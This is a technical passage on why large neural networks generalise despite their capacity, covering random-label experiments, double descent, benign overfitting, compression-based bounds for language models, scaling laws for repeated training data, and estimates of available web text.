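Zhang and colleagues showed how little the capacity of a network reveals about its behaviour. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. This leaves nothing to learn, so we might expect training to fail. It worked almost as easily as before, with the same settings and only a modestly longer training time. These are their results for two networks without any regularisation, meaning methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting:

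| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (designed for images) | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 86% |
| Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 10% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10% |

Inception's generalisation gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Only the labels changed, so the network's size, design, training method and VC dimension cannot by themselves explain the difference. Two of the networks are nearly the same size and both fit the training data perfectly, but one is far better on new images.

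Regularisation doesn't explain the result either. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay and random cropping, Inception's test accuracy on true labels rose only from 86% to 89%. They also trained a larger version of Inception on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, and it reached 95% training accuracy on random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training is not limited to a small set of simple functions. If it were, the set would not contain a function that fits random labels, and the training error on those labels would have stayed high. The classical view therefore cannot be defended by supposing that training keeps the network's effective capacity low.

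### Why held-out error peaks and then falls

Belkin and colleagues extended the classical curve to much larger models. They classified 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a model that combines random features of each image. As they added features, the error on new images first followed the U shape. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training example and its predictions on new images were useless. With more features, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

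The peak comes from how the model fits noise. With far fewer features than examples, the model can't fit each example's error separately, so the errors largely average out. When there are as many features as examples, there is generally only one exact fit, and it may require very large coefficients. Suppose some combination of features barely varies in the training data, and its value is only 0.01 where the model still has to fit a measurement error of 1. Its coefficient then has to be 100. On a new example where the combination has a value of 1, the prediction is off by 100.

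Past that point, many settings fit the data exactly, and the training method usually finds one with small coefficients. Suppose the model has 100 spare features, each equal to 1 or −1 on the awkward example. It can fit the error of 1 with 100 coefficients of size 0.01. On a new example the signs agree only by chance, so the contributions mostly cancel and the prediction is off by about 0.1. With 10,000 spare features, it would be off by about 0.01. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

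For independent random features of equal strength, we can calculate the damage exactly. With n examples and p features, noise adds an average squared error of p/(n − p − 1) when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is well above it, in multiples of the noise variance. With 100 examples:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
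| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The same formula implies that adding data can increase the error, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). If the model has 200 features, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the error due to noise from 1.0 to 21, because the extra data moves the model towards the peak.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then found double descent in modern deep networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, as *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes. The pattern appeared both as network size increased and as training continued. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recreates the pattern during training, in which a single network's test error falls, rises and falls again. So a rise in test error isn't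 always permanent, although few developers would train for thousands of epochs to see whether it reverses.

Wrong labels strongly affect whether the peak in test error appears. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), small networks trained on handwritten digits with clean labels improved as they grew, and the peak appeared only after the researchers corrupted some labels. On CIFAR-10, they found a peak without corrupting any labels, and they suspect this is because that dataset already contains more labelling mistakes.

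Double descent probably isn't what keeps large language models from overfitting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because developers stop training early. Another likely reason is that the models are too small for their data. As a rule of thumb, Belkin and colleagues expect a network to fit all its training data when it has about as many parameters as the number of examples multiplied by the number of possible classes. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If each token is an example and each entry in a 50,000-token vocabulary is a class, it would have needed 70 quadrillion parameters, a million times as many as it had. The rule is crude for text, where the next token is often predictable, but a large language model in its first epoch is clearly far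 from fitting its data exactly. Double descent is relevant here mainly because it disproves the claim that adding parameters must eventually increase overfitting.

### When fitting noise is harmless

The protection from noise in the last column of the table comes with a loss of signal. With 10,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the smallest exact fit captures only about 1% of the real pattern, because it spreads the signal as thinly as the noise. To fit noise harmlessly, a model has to treat signal and noise differently.

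Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this is possible. They studied a linear model that fits noisy data exactly and uses the smallest coefficients that do so. The data varies a lot in some directions and very little in others. If the real pattern lies mostly in a few strong directions, the model can learn it there and hide the noise in the many weak ones, which hardly affect predictions. Up to constant factors, the squared error that noise adds is:

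noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions, and R is the effective number of weak directions. R is the square of the sum of the weak directions' variances, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances, so it equals the actual number of weak directions if they all have the same variance. The number k is the smallest for which the weak directions' total variance is at least a constant times n times the largest variance among them.

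With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, so the noise adds almost no error. With only 5,000 weak directions, the bracket is 0.21. If no suitable dividing line between strong and weak directions exists well below n, the added error is always at least a fixed fraction of the noise.

The model needs far more unimportant directions than examples, but their total variance must be small compared with the number of examples, or they would distort the real pattern. Bartlett and colleagues found that meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet. If there are infinitely many directions with fixed variances, the variance of the kth largest has to fall at almost exactly the rate 1/k. A wider range of rates works if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The seedling cubic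 had four coefficients for four readings, so it had no spare directions to absorb the errors.

Deep networks are not linear models, and noise harmed their generalisation in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

### Guarantees from compression

A more useful guarantee depends on the function that training actually found, and in particular on how briefly we can describe it. At most 2^k models have a description of exactly k bits. Any one bad model is very unlikely to look good on a large sample by luck. If the list of candidates is short compared with the sample, it is unlikely that any bad model on it does. So when a model with a short description fits the data well, it will probably also do well on new data. For error rates, the bound is:

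error on new data − training error ≤ √[(k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The method for describing models must be fixed before anyone sees the training data, and the training examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the new data. PAC-Bayes bounds are a more general version of this approach. Researchers assign probabilities to the possible models in advance, and the bound is looser if training leads to a model that was assigned a low probability.

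Inception's 1.65 million parameters take up about 53 million bits at ordinary precision, so with 50,000 images the bound is 19, or 1,900 percentage points. If someone could compress the trained network to 1,000 bytes, the bound would be 24 points. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because that is how much information 50,000 random choices among ten classes contain. Its bound therefore can't fall below 107 points and remains vacuous, as it should. Compressed size can differ between these two cases, whereas the VC dimension is the same for both.

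*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

### Applying the guarantee to language models

Generalisation is harder to bound for text because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, which Lotfi and colleagues published in 2024. They treated each document as one example. Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so Lotfi and colleagues had to compress the model by a factor of more than 100, which ruined its performance. Later that year, they counted tokens instead, which gave the bound far more data. They compared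 the loss on each token with the expected loss if only that token were redrawn after the same preceding text.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token version for models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla law recommends. Their bound is:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + Q

C is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits kept per parameter, C is (N/D)·b·ln 2, plus a negligible amount for the chance that the bound fails. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary size V of 50,000 and b = 3, in which C is about 1/9.

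| Term | What it measures | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C·ln V | Compressed size per token, times the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ·√C | How much the loss varies from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | The cost of giving every token a small minimum probability, so that no single loss is unlimited | 0.47 |
| Q | The loss added by rounding the weights to b bits | 0.10 |

These add up to about 1.8, so a model with a training loss of 2 has an expected loss of at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. This is a meaningful guarantee for a model with billions of parameters, but it is very loose, since the actual gap in a first epoch is close to zero. It applies to the rounded and smoothed version of the model, and only to new tokens after passages from the training data, so it doesn't directly cover new documents.

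On Pythia models with b set to 4, the bound improved as model size increased. However, its two largest terms depend only on C and V, so they stay constant when b and the ratio of parameters to tokens are fixed. The gap shrank only because the two small terms did.

To show that the large terms can shrink as well, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model takes from its data during training by adding up how far the loss on each new token was above the model's final loss. In the Pythia models, this total grew only with about the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token falls as models get bigger. If the Chinchilla law holds, C falls in proportion to 1/D^β, which with β = 0.37 means that ten times the data divides it by 2.3. This argument assumes the scaling law, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't explain why the law holds. The estimate also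 doesn't provide a way to actually compress the model.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for compressing trained models. A student model generates candidate training examples, and a teacher model trained on real text selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same initial student and random numbers can rebuild the trained student from the list of selections. The list is short because recording a selection takes many bits only when the teacher's and student's predictions differ. Models trained at the Chinchilla ratio compressed to about one bit per parameter. Bits per parameter fell with model size, following a power law when the smallest models were excluded. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

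These bounds are the tightest so far for models with billions of parameters, and they improve with scale. If the power law continues, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks towards zero. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the compressed size had grown as fast as the amount of data, scaling might have reached a gap that would not close, and better training results might no longer have carried over to new text. However, their guarantee covers the student, which imitates the ordinary model, and not the ordinary model itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to post-training by compressing only the change in the weights, since the pretrained model is already known.

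### How much of this was ever a mystery

Wilson argues that statisticians had the necessary theory for decades. The compression bounds use old ideas, and physicists described double descent as early as 1989. He also reproduces the surprising behaviour with simple models, including a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty that increases with each power. The polynomial uses the higher powers only when simpler curves can't fit the data, so it can fit pure noise perfectly and still do well on structured data. Wilson calls this kind of preference for simpler curves a soft inductive bias. A strong enough penalty on the squared and cubed terms would have kept the seedling cubic close to the straight line.

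In 2016, Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these large networks are simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure, and he is right that the theory can accommodate their results. But the bounds start from a trained model that compresses well. They don't explain why training finds one, or why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of all possible parameter settings as a network gets bigger. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew settings at random until the network fitted the training data, and it generalised about as well as a normally trained one. He still describes larger models' bias towards simple solutions as an open question.

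### Memorising without overfitting

Large language models can also memorise a lot of their training text before they start to overfit. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters for many epochs on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a training token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction, and counted overfitting as starting in the first epoch in which held-out loss rose. Larger models memorised the text in fewer epochs and generally memorised more of it before overfitting began.

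The researchers also added some new text to the training data once, then measured how much of it the model could still predict correctly as training continued. This share fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

As Tirumala and colleagues note, this measure of memorisation is accuracy on the training data. Anyone who knows English can complete many sentences they have never read, and a bigger model will get more tokens right partly because it has learned the language better. So the results probably overstate how much the models stored word for word. The models also eventually overfitted, so the experiment shows only that memorisation and overfitting don't have to start at the same time.

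Memorising may even help models learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that larger models learn more partly because they can retain a rare pattern until it next appears in the data. A smaller model would have overwritten it by then.

### Where the guarantees stop

Together, these results show that size alone doesn't force a model to overfit, but they are much less reassuring when a model goes over scarce data many times. The bounds count only distinct examples, so extra epochs don't raise that count, even though the model can keep storing more details. If a billion-parameter model trains on only 100 million unique tokens, the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' bound is about 225, far above the loss of 11 for random guessing. When Qiu and colleagues applied their own bound to repeated passes over 100 million tokens, it was lowest after about one epoch. The true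 loss can keep falling while a bound on it rises, so further training may still help, and only experiments can show how many epochs are worthwhile.

All these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. If a model has learned chemistry and then starts on law, we can't infer from a small generalisation gap in chemistry how well it will learn law or how much chemistry it will remember afterwards.

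## What happens when training data is repeated

When developers run short of good text, they can train on the same text for extra epochs. This repetition has produced the clearest cases of overfitting stopping language models from improving. Researchers can now predict fairly well when this will happen, at least in small models.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect by training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They stopped each run near its lowest held-out loss and fitted this formula:

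L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^α

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and N_c, D_c and α are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the term D_c/D disappears. Scarce data raises the loss by a percentage that depends only on N^0.74/D. To keep that percentage from growing, a model with 8 times the parameters needs about 5 times the data, and one with 1,000 times the parameters needs about 166 times the data.

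Kaplan and colleagues' standard training run was long enough for almost six passes over the full dataset. They saw no overfitting on the full dataset, except possibly in the very largest models. Because they stopped training early, their formula describes performance that approaches a limit as models grow on any given dataset, and never gets worse.

### When repeated text is nearly as good as new text

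In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much models gain from each extra epoch. They trained more than 400 models, some for up to 1,500 epochs. In one of their largest comparisons, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained once on 178 billion tokens.

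To model this, they replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number, the effective data. For U unique tokens and R epochs, it is:

effective data = U × [1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))]

The constant R\*, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeats lose their value. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 64 are worth 15.8. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 epochs of new text. In a similar formula for model size, parameters beyond the best number for a single pass also lose value, and do so faster than repeated tokens.

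In the formula, effective data and effective parameters can only grow, so the predicted loss flattens but never rises. In the experiments, however, the loss of models trained for 44 epochs began rising partway through training and finished well above the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation, or in the extreme case a smaller model, to prevent it. They may be right, but a developer also needs to know at what point the loss starts to rise, which this formula can't predict.

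Stopping after one epoch would be a mistake too. With 100 million unique tokens, the best model for one epoch has about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs more than halved the loss.

### A law in which the loss can rise

Lovelace and colleagues set out to model the reversal. Their training runs use models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 epochs. The runs with more than one epoch use only models with 25 million to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens.

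They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the one-epoch runs alone. They then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and measured how far the real loss was above the prediction. This excess was larger for bigger models, smaller datasets and more repeats. Their simplest law adds it as a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R·U)^β + P·(R−1)·N/U

Here R−1 is the number of repeats after the first pass, and P, estimated at 0.023, is the only new constant. A repeated token lowers the third term just as a new token would, but it also raises the last term, the penalty. With a single epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

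A second version raises N/U to a power, but the best power was 1.05, so this changes little. The fullest version has four constants, and its penalty is:

P·(R−1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The fitted exponents are δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Doubling the number of repeats multiplies this penalty by 3.2, so each extra epoch adds more to it than the one before. Doubling the model's size multiplies the penalty by 2.5.

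We can use their constants to predict the loss of a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If every token were new | 3.90 | 3.54 | 3.27 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Effective-data formula, refitted | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Penalty law with four constants | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 3.41 |

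The formulas agree for the first few epochs. After about eight epochs, the penalty grows faster than the benefit of more training, and the loss starts to rise.

Among runs with more than one epoch, the simplest penalty law explained 95% of the variation in loss and the most detailed explained 99%, while the refitted effective-data formula explained 58%. The penalty laws also did better on 158 of Muennighoff's runs, explaining 94% to 96% of the variation in the multi-epoch ones, compared with 84% to 87% for the effective-data formula. But δ was only 1.04 on those runs, so the finding that each epoch does more damage than the last may depend on the training setup.

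A scaling law can fit existing data well and still lead to bad decisions. Lovelace and colleagues therefore calculated the best model size and number of epochs under each law for three combinations of unique data and compute, then trained those models. The table gives each model's parameter count, epochs and held-out loss.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law | Effective data and parameters | Penalty law |
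| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280 million, 12 epochs: 3.23 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 3.17 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 2.94 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 2.93 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 3.02 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 2.96 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 2.88 |

The penalty law gave the lowest loss each time. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute under the Chinchilla law raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.02. Under the penalty law, the extra compute went into a much larger model trained for fewer epochs, and the loss fell from 2.92 to 2.88.

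The evidence from practical tasks is weaker. The models chosen with the penalty law also had the best average scores on 19 language tasks. But when Lovelace and colleagues reran the 700-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens, it scored 1.36 bits per byte, which was worse than the original 1.30 and no better than its rivals. Held-out loss differed by only 0.002 between the two runs, so the comparison of losses is much more reliable.

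### What a repeated token is worth

Extra epochs can improve a model and still be much worse than new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares a model trained for several epochs with two others. One stopped after a single epoch on the same text, which shows how much repetition helps. The other was trained on equally many tokens that were all new, which shows how far repetition falls short of new text.

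They define the value of a repeated token as the number of new tokens that would have brought the same improvement, divided by the number of repeated tokens. For example, they trained a 59-million-parameter model for two passes over the same 25 billion tokens. They estimate that it did as well as it would have after one pass over 46.2 billion tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion new tokens, which gives each repeated token a value of 0.85.

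The main experiments used five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. The value then fell, fastest in models with few training tokens per parameter. After eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth an average of about 0.65 of a new token in models with 300 training tokens per parameter, but were worthless or harmful in models with 5.

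The cost followed a simple formula:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R−1)·N/U

N is the total number of parameters, including the embeddings that represent tokens. This z is the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues multiply by P, and two teams with different training methods found almost the same dependence on it. Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text, which no effective-data formula can reproduce.

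Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.3 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens. After 4 epochs, z is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the excess loss is about 0.02 bits per byte. After 16 epochs, z is 4.5 and the excess is about 0.10. The excess is measured against a model trained on 4 billion or 16 billion new tokens, so these figures don't mean that 16 epochs are worse than one.

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones. It is approximately:

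critical epoch count = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

In this formula, D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, so D/N grows with every epoch. The count is about 5.4 epochs for the model with 0.3 billion parameters, about 8 for a model with 100 training tokens per parameter, and about 11 for one with 300. It hardly depends on the model's size.

They also trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. This table shows the held-out loss of five of them, in bits per byte:

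| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 1.203 | 1.172 | 1.152 | 1.141 | 1.131 | 1.132 |
| 59 million | 1.134 | 1.093 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.044 | 1.040 |
| 252 million | 1.084 | 1.035 | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.028 |
| 1 billion | 1.070 | 1.006 | 0.979 | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 1.054 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 |

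The model with 252 million parameters, which is close to the worked example, did best at eight epochs. At 16 it was about as good as at four, so the last 12 epochs brought no net improvement. The model with 2 billion parameters overfitted much sooner. After 16 epochs it predicted new text worse than a model less than a hundredth of its size. But at four epochs it had the lowest loss in the table, so a developer who stops training in time still benefits from the larger model.

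This casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. From the main grid, Chai and Xiong calculated that with 1 billion unique tokens the loss is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, and that using more compute would raise it. They infer that a fixed supply of text limits the useful size of a model. But in their own experiment, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters did better than any smaller one. Those models had at most four training tokens per parameter, fewer than any of the repeated runs in the grid, and the paper allows for further gains at such low ratios.

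### Should a larger model take fewer epochs?

The three studies differ on how to use extra compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues would increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues would eventually move to larger models and fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong would increase both at about the same rate until the loss stops improving.

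How many epochs a model can train for before its loss rises depends on whether the supply of unique text grows with the model. If the supply is fixed, z grows in proportion to the model, and overfitting starts earlier. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of epochs fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. If the unique text grows in step with the model, z stays almost constant for a given number of epochs. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

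Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the same contrast when they repeated only the specialist text within a larger mix. With a fixed amount of training data, larger models did best with fewer repeats than smaller ones. When total training tokens grew in proportion to model size, the best number of repeats rose slightly.

The best way to divide extra compute between a larger model and more repeats depends on the formula for the penalty. When U is fixed, compute is proportional to N × R, and z is nearly proportional to the same product. Doubling the model size and halving the number of repeats therefore leaves z roughly unchanged. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, this trade hardly changes the penalty, so the best balance stays close to the one for new text. Under the fullest law from Lovelace and colleagues, the number of repeats has a larger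 exponent than model size, so the same trade reduces the penalty by about a fifth, and larger models do better once the penalty becomes important.

The two studies also cover different conditions. All three models chosen with the penalty law had fewer than four training tokens per parameter, while the repeated runs in Chai and Xiong's grid had at least five. The apparent contradiction may arise partly because the best strategy changes as text becomes scarcer.

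Muennighoff's advice seems to depend on poorly fitted constants. Lovelace and colleagues found that his team had taken the constants of the Chinchilla law from DeepMind's experiments on the same dataset instead of fitting them to its own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's one-epoch runs. With refitted constants, the law explained 99% and favoured larger models and fewer epochs, the opposite of Muennighoff's advice.

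One result from Muennighoff's team doesn't fit this explanation. When the team tested its advice on 25 billion unique tokens, the model it recommended, with 27% fewer parameters and more epochs, had a lower loss than the one chosen with the Chinchilla law. This is a single comparison, but it used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. It would be worth repeating before anyone treats the question as settled.

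### Repeating a small part of the data

Real training sets usually repeat only some of their text, because developers miss duplicates or want more text on a scarce subject. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated portion. The held-out loss could fall, rise and fall again during training, a pattern called double descent. Repetition did the most damage to models that had almost perfectly memorised the repeated text.

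When half of the training tokens were repeats, the rise became a long plateau in the worst-affected models with 800 million parameters. A developer could easily mistake this plateau for a limit on what the model can learn. The repeats also disproportionately harmed copying, in which a model reuses a sequence from earlier in the same passage, and induction heads, the components that do this. Some abilities can therefore suffer more than the average loss suggests.

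Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents, but the researchers varied the number of documents and how often each appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. Larger pools with fewer repeats were less harmful, and tiny pools with thousands of repeats were generally less harmful too.

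At the peak, the loss was only 1% to 4% higher than without repetition, but even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. With the worst repetition, the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a model trained without repetition using 67% of the compute, even though 90% of its training tokens were unique. The 67% figure depends on a scaling law fitted to just six models, so Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident in the peak itself than in exactly how much compute it wastes.

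They reproduced the peak in a linear regression that used only some of the relevant features. The omitted features act like noise. Suppose someone estimates an average from 1,000 independent readings, each with an error variance of 1. The expected squared error is 0.001. If 100 of the readings are copies of a single one, their identical errors don't cancel out, so the expected squared error rises to 0.011.

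A model with many adjustable coefficients can partly avoid the harm from repeated data. If only a few examples repeat, it can fit them with a few coefficients and leave the rest almost unchanged. If a large set repeats only twice, no single error has much influence. Repetition does the most harm between these cases, when the repeated examples have a lot of influence and are too numerous to fit with only a few coefficients.

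Chai and Xiong repeated parts of the training data up to 32 times and never found a measurable improvement over using new text. The repetition did only about a quarter of the harm that their formula for repeating a whole dataset would predict. Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages did slightly more harm than spreading them out.

The timing of the repeats mattered much more. Training on each section of the text several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset each time. Yet this order almost eliminated the generalisation gap, the difference between loss on old and new text. The models had become worse at predicting both, so the small gap did not mean that training had succeeded.

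For a specialist corpus inside a larger mix, a useful law for the held-out loss adds the training loss to the generalisation gap and models each as a power of the number of training tokens, T:

specialist loss = c + a·T^(−b) + g·T^h

The training loss falls towards c while the gap keeps growing, so their sum can reach a minimum and then rise. All the constants except a depend on the share of specialist text in the mix. A corpus of 300 million tokens that makes up 5% of the mix repeats 33 times in a run of 200 billion tokens, and 67 times in a run twice as long. A share that works well in a short run can therefore cause overfitting in a longer one.

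### Why there is a best number of passes

Li and colleagues explain the turning point with another linear regression, in which each example is about one fact. Some facts are common, others are rare, and all the examples contain noise. With each pass over the data, the learner gets closer to the average of its examples of a fact, so it learns more of both the fact and the noise.

Extra passes over the data do most of their harm on rare facts. Suppose the true value of a fact is 1 and each example of it has noise with a variance of 1. If the fact appears nine times, fitting those examples completely leaves an expected squared error of 0.11, and stopping at the best point leaves 0.10. If it appears once, fitting the example completely leaves an error of 1, the same as never learning the fact, while stopping halfway leaves 0.5.

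A larger dataset contains more examples of each fact, so we would expect more passes over it to be useful. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved a version of this for linear regression. They calculated how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match K passes over the original. For small K, this multiple is about K, so each extra pass is almost as good as new data. As K increases, the multiple levels off at a value that grows with the size of the original dataset. In one of the two cases they studied, that value grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, so a trillion examples would support about twice as many useful passes as a million.

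Muennighoff's formula doesn't include this effect, because it uses the same R\* for datasets of every size. Chai and Xiong's critical epoch count does rise when a model of a given size has more data. But when Li and colleagues varied the amount of unique specialist text fourfold, with the model and total training held fixed, the best number of repeats hardly changed.

Their theory also implies that noisier text should tolerate fewer passes. In their experiments on code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, the subjects with the lowest loss benefited from the most repeats, and mathematics did best at around five. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite in seven text sources. Training for 16 epochs did the most harm on code, which had the least varied vocabulary, while the loss on books had not started to rise. The two teams measured predictability differently, and only one mixed the repeated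 text with web text. With so few types of text tested, it is hard to say which tolerate repetition best.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these measurements come from models far smaller than the ones companies release. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, is almost 200 times as large as the biggest model in Chai and Xiong's grid and 140 times as large as the biggest in Lovelace and colleagues' multi-epoch grid.

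If excess loss depends only on z, it doesn't change when model size and data grow in proportion. A 70-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 350 billion unique tokens would have an excess loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, the same as a 0.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 billion. The formula also gives about 0.01 for Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs. That is roughly 1% of the loss, and his team measured 0.5%, which is a reasonable match for a model 24 times larger than any in the grid.

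Other results make the extrapolation less certain. In separate runs on mixed text, Chai and Xiong found that the penalty for the same z fell to about a third when the model was ten times larger. If that trend continues for another factor of 200 in size, the penalty would be about 11 times smaller than the main formula implies. By contrast, when Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated a tenth of the tokens, the worst-case share of compute wasted grew with model size, from 19% in their smallest model to 33% in their largest. But their fitted trend for the most harmful number of repeats can't hold all the way to a model of Chinchilla's size, because it gives about one repeat there, which would mean no repetition at all.

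The training method also affects the constants. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, while Lovelace and colleagues made weight decay ten times stronger than usual, which reduced P by about 70%.

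## How far the limit set by scarce data can be pushed back

The laws for repeated data apply to ordinary training methods and a fixed supply of text. Developers can change both, so we need to know how much text exists and how much more a model could learn from it.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by humans. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

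Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, but training on that text for several epochs makes it worth three to five times its size. Adjusting for both gives an estimated effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which already includes the benefit of repetition. If a fifth of the indexed web is usable, there are only about 100 trillion unique tokens.

In 2024, the largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would match the stock of 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The median forecast for that point was therefore 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models take less compute to run, and this brings the date forward. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter,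 the stock would last until 2027.

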